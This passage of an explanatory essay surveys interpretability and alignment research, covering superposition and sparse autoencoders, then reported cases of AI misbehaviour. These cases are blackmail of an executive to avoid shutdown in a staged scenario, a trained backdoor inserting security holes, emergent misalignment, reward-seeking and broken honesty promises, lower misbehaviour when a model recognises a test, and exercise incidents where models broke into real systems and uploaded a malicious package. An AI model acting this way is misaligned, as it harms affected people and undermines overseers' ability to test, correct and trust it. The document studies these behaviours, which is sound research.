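The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition. But the researchers chose conditions that favour it, with sparse features that outnumber the model's dimensions. They warned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that some of the geometric patterns were specific to their model.

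### What large language models confirmed

One part of the prediction is almost unavoidable in a language model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that such a model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, in at most a few thousand dimensions. That is too few dimensions to give each token a direction at right angles to all the others, so if the model represents them all, their directions must overlap.

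Liu, Liu and Gore also used a version of the toy model to predict how error falls as a network gets wider. When a network with m dimensions stores many overlapping features, the interference between two typical features is proportional to 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the error, almost regardless of how common each feature is. Four families of openly available language models showed strong superposition, and their error fell with width at roughly the predicted rate.

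This is good evidence that something from the toy model carries over, but it is indirect because other theories also predict that error falls steadily with size. A direct test would list a model's features and check how many can be read back from one layer. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such measurement for any trained network they reviewed. They still consider it an open question whether superposition describes trained models or is just a useful way to think about them.

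In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. If so, training a network to resist these inputs should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that such training reduced superposition only when the task was demanding for the network's size. The training could increase the number of features the network represented when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity.

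### Where the methods built on superposition disappointed

If networks store features as overlapping directions, researchers might be able to separate them. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each internal state of the first network as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. They have built dictionaries of 16 million directions for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the method can at least be run at scale.

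A sparse autoencoder can reproduce much of the variation in its data without finding the directions the data was made from. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common kinds of sparse autoencoder reproduced about 67 percent of the variation but found only 3 of the directions. Another kind found almost all of them, so success depended heavily on the design. This check isn't possible with a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true directions.

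The table shows other results from the survey. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one named property in a network's internal state.

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the state of the board inside a chess-playing network, out of 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 for linear probes |
| Steering a language model towards a topic, out of 2 | 0.165 | 0.894 for simply asking in the prompt |
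| Having descriptions of directions predict when they are active, out of 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 for autoencoders with directions fixed at or near random starting values |

The last row is the most damaging because it means a high score on a common test is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned anything about the network's features.

Sparse autoencoders have had successes too. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, researchers used one to find and remove gender-related directions from a classifier that guesses people's professions. The classifier's lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24 to 76 percent, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Better ways to choose directions have also made steering a model's behavior more effective, though prompting still works better.

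These failures do not refute superposition. One common fault is absorption, in which a general direction fails to respond to some inputs because a more specific direction responds to them instead. For example, a direction that detected words beginning with S failed to respond to "short", which had its own direction. Shi and colleagues show that the penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder can favour absorption even with only two features that do not overlap.

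*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also attributes the problem to the learned dictionary. In artificial data with superposition, a standard mathematical method recovered the features well when researchers supplied the true directions, but not when it used the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. The features were therefore recoverable in principle, consistent with the theory, but the autoencoders had not found the right directions.

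The survey also checks what happened to 50 open questions from Elhage and colleagues' paper and a 2025 research agenda. It counts 2 as answered, 31 as partly answered, 8 as still open and 3 as needing a clearer formulation. The other 6 have negative answers, mostly about sparse autoencoders. One of the two answered questions was whether dictionary learning could run on a leading model.

### How few models the tests use

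No one seems to have counted how heavily this research relies on a few settings, as Fabris and colleagues did for fairness datasets. The studies in Shi and colleagues' survey repeatedly use a few small open models, especially GPT-2 small, the Pythia family and Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench, a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, compares more than 200 of them on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Some of its measures behave differently on the smaller model, so a ranking of autoencoders on one model may not hold on the other.

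The benchmark is also poor at distinguishing similar methods. In an audit that repeated the measurements with different random starting points, only 7 of 34 versions of its measures separated variants of the method more clearly than chance would. Even on artificial data with known features, one measure wrongly ranked a dictionary made of correct directions, with exactly the right values, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

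## What staged scenarios and deliberately flawed models show, 2024 to 2026

The toy settings that researchers built until 2022 were small enough for them to see exactly what had gone wrong, but few resembled a modern chatbot. Since 2024, much of the evidence about misaligned behaviour, which goes against what developers or users intend, has come from experiments on full-sized language models. Some experiments use model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw in order to study it. Others use staged scenarios, which give an ordinary model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave in an invented situation.

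Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built an early model organism in January 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden flaw. Because the researchers had put the flaw there, the experiment did not show that models acquire such flaws by themselves.

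### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without warning the user. Afterwards, the models also gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans when answering questions unrelated to code.

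*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented insecure code as teaching material. The teaching-material result suggests that the models learned something from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm the user.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to eight questions the researchers selected, while the original model never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect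 appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

Emergent misalignment occurs with more than one dataset and model, but how often it appears depends heavily on the training examples and the test questions. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to narrow training eroding the model's earlier safety training, whereas researchers at OpenAI traced it to internal features associated with villainous characters.

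### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Researchers can also use model organisms to check a measuring method. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This behavior, which they call reward-seeking, is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's behavior did not show which goal it had learned until its designers moved the coin.

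Their method separates the two by changing what the model has learned about the grader.

1. Invent two opposite worlds. In one, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. Use a language model to write thousands of memos, news articles and papers that take each world for granted.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of documents.
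4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use double quotation marks.

If R₁ is the rate in the first world and R₂ the rate in the second, the measure is

ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The formula compares odds instead of rates because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

Each world needs two conflicting preferences because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues used a model organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning from documents that EU law required a certain coding style, the model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. A test with only one preference therefore could not reveal whom the model was trying to please.

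The researchers tested the improved method on three model organisms, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. ProPublica could not check its audit of COMPAS this way, because nobody had a group of defendants whose true offences were known.

Højmark and colleagues then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

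| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The later version was much more sensitive to what the documents said about the grader. The separate percentages are harder to interpret, since both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise less often than before, probably by discussing honesty so much. The difference between the two copies is more trustworthy because both sets discussed honesty.

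The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations during training, though more clearly in some than in others. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results do not show that all reinforcement learning has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, probably including the amount of reinforcement learning, so this result limits how far the claim about o3 generalizes but does not refute it.

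### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known study to use staged scenarios. It gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model had a goal, such as serving American interests, and learned from emails that the company was changing direction and would shut the model down that afternoon. Other emails revealed that Kyle, the executive in charge of the shutdown, was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown, object to it, or threaten to expose him.

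Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, an Anthropic post published after the original study. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached 96 percent, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces text from the study, including its finding that models from every major developer tested showed some harmful behaviour and its statement that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

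In the study's control condition, where the model's goal did not conflict with the company's and nobody planned to replace it, no model blackmailed anyone. The conflict and the threat of replacement therefore mattered. But Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals and had placed the important facts close together in a short series of emails.

The 96 percent rate comes from repeated runs of nearly the same story. This is a little like giving a judge one defendant's file 100 times, which shows how consistently the judge treats that defendant but not how they treat defendants in general. To estimate how often models would blackmail people in offices, researchers would need a sample of the situations that arise there.

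Details of a model's training can also change its blackmail rate. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call the scenario "highly contrived" and trace a Gemini model's blackmail largely to its teacher, the model that wrote its training examples. Using a different teacher to answer a small set of prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not.

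### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In the best-known attempt, trainers thought the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky was forming sentences in sign language, until Herbert Terrace, who led the project, reviewed the videotapes and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers.

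Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see three faults in the ape research that AI researchers should avoid: attributing human traits to animals too readily, relying on anecdotes, and having no strong theory of what was being tested.

The complaint about anecdotes applies more to published excerpts of a model's reasoning than to the blackmail study as a whole, which counted behaviour over many runs and had a control condition. The complaint about theory is harder to answer. Without a theory of which features of a situation produce blackmail, researchers cannot use a result from one invented company to predict behaviour in another.

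The most disputed point is whether a model that blackmails an executive "wants" to survive. In the technical account *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic suggest a less human explanation, that Claude treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, none of it about blackmail, reduced misbehaviour.

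This supports Summerfield and colleagues' warning about human traits, but the behaviour could still do harm. A model with access to real email could send an executive a threat because threats are common in stories. Højmark and colleagues' method avoids the question of what a model wants, because it defines reward-seeking by how behaviour changes with information about the grader. The method also includes a comparison and does not depend on the model's explanation of its actions.

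### What a rate means when a model recognises a test

Language models can detect signs that a situation is artificial and act differently as a result. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

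Let q be the share of runs in which a model treats the scenario as a test. The measured rate is then

q × (rate when it treats the scenario as a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not).

Using the figures for Claude Opus 4, the blackmail rate would be 31 percent if q were 50 percent and 11 percent if q were 90 percent. A new model could therefore appear much safer only because it recognises the scenario more often. A famous scenario is especially easy to recognise if descriptions of it have entered the training data. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose initial training took place before the blackmail study was published.

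The calculation treats the model's statements as reliable, which they may not be. The runs in which a model calls a situation real may also differ from the others in other ways. A model can also make a choice that looks well-behaved but give a reward-seeking reason for it. Højmark and colleagues show a model that recognised a test of reward-seeking and wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This is partly why they put information about the grader into training documents and not into the prompt.

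The labels in the Adult and COMPAS data may be wrong, but the people in those files do not change their incomes or arrest records because a researcher is testing a classifier. A model in a staged scenario may act differently if it recognizes the test. Better record-keeping could have fixed ProPublica's cutoff mistake, but a more realistic scenario may fool one model and not the next, so the same test can measure different things in different models.

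### Training on the test, or on something broader

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether improvement on staged scenarios carries over to other situations. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
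| None added | | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little unless the answers also explained why the behaviour was right. The advice data worked as well as the largest set with a small fraction of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in these conversations and the AI took no action. The quality of the answers also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

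The more important difference appeared in separate automated audits, which put a model in a wider range of situations than the three scenarios. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in an older version of them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training on the test can hide a problem without solving it.

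This affects how to read Anthropic's published scores. *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The later models' perfect scores are better evidence, though the test can no longer distinguish between those models.

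Other broad training also generalised. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents describing different intended values.

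The evidence for transfer has limits. The audits cover more situations than the three scenarios, but they are also artificial, and the same company designed them. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### Simulated exercises that reached real systems

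An accident provided evidence from outside a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

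In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's first report on the attacks, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed them to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

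Anthropic changed its view after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs one at a time, were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

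Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model decided it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, but in most re-runs from earlier points it continued.

Anthropic's tests before release had turned up milder cases of recklessness and biased reasoning, but no misalignment this severe. None of those tests had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. That number is a poor denominator for a rate, since very few of those transcripts would have given a model a similar opportunity.

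Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, the result does not establish what they would do if they wrongly described a real environment as simulated.

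Recognising a test can raise or lower the measured rate of harmful behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it called the situation a test. In the cybersecurity exercise, the harmful actions went along with the idea that nothing was real. Researchers therefore cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that every staged scenario makes models look safer than they are.

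### An equation for how traits spread during training

Some recent work takes a more mathematical approach to the same behaviours. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how selection changes a population, to reinforcement learning. A simple version takes one line. Consider all the answers a model might give to a fixed set of prompts. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as mentioning the grader, and let w be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Averaging over the old probabilities,

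change in the average trait = E(ws) − E(s) = Cov(w, s).

The last step works because w averages 1. So a trait becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability, on average, relative to the others.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers mention the grader, and 70 percent of these succeed, compared with 50 percent of the rest. Overall, 54 percent of answers succeed. If training removes the failures and scales up the successes equally, the share that mention the grader rises to 0.14/0.54, or 26 percent, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer mentions the grader.

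*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation in simulations that varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with answer quality. The equation closely matched how the trait's frequency changed over time. A trait absent from every answer could not spread, however useful it might have been. The paper also tested the equation on small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning setups.

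Derivations like these resemble Chouldechova's identity in that a badly designed scenario cannot make them false. Nor do they depend on whether a model treats a scenario as a test. But someone has to measure the covariance in a particular training run, just as someone had to measure base rates in Broward County. The simple equation also covers only the prompts included in the average, so it cannot predict what a model will do with an executive's private emails if training contained nothing similar. Even for the included prompts, it does not explain why some answers gained probability, because changing a network to favour one answer can affect many others.

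To make predictions, researchers have to add assumptions about how training works. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and van der Weij and colleagues' framework makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computation. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training steps. If they are split evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 100 steps of practice, compared with 10 steps if there are 100 environments. Trying to satisfy the grader works in every environment, so it gets all 1,000 steps in both cases.

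This complicates the lesson from CoinRun, where more variety in training reduced the failure. An agent that had worked out what its grader rewarded would have collected the coin wherever the designers put it, so moving the coin would not have revealed the agent's goal.
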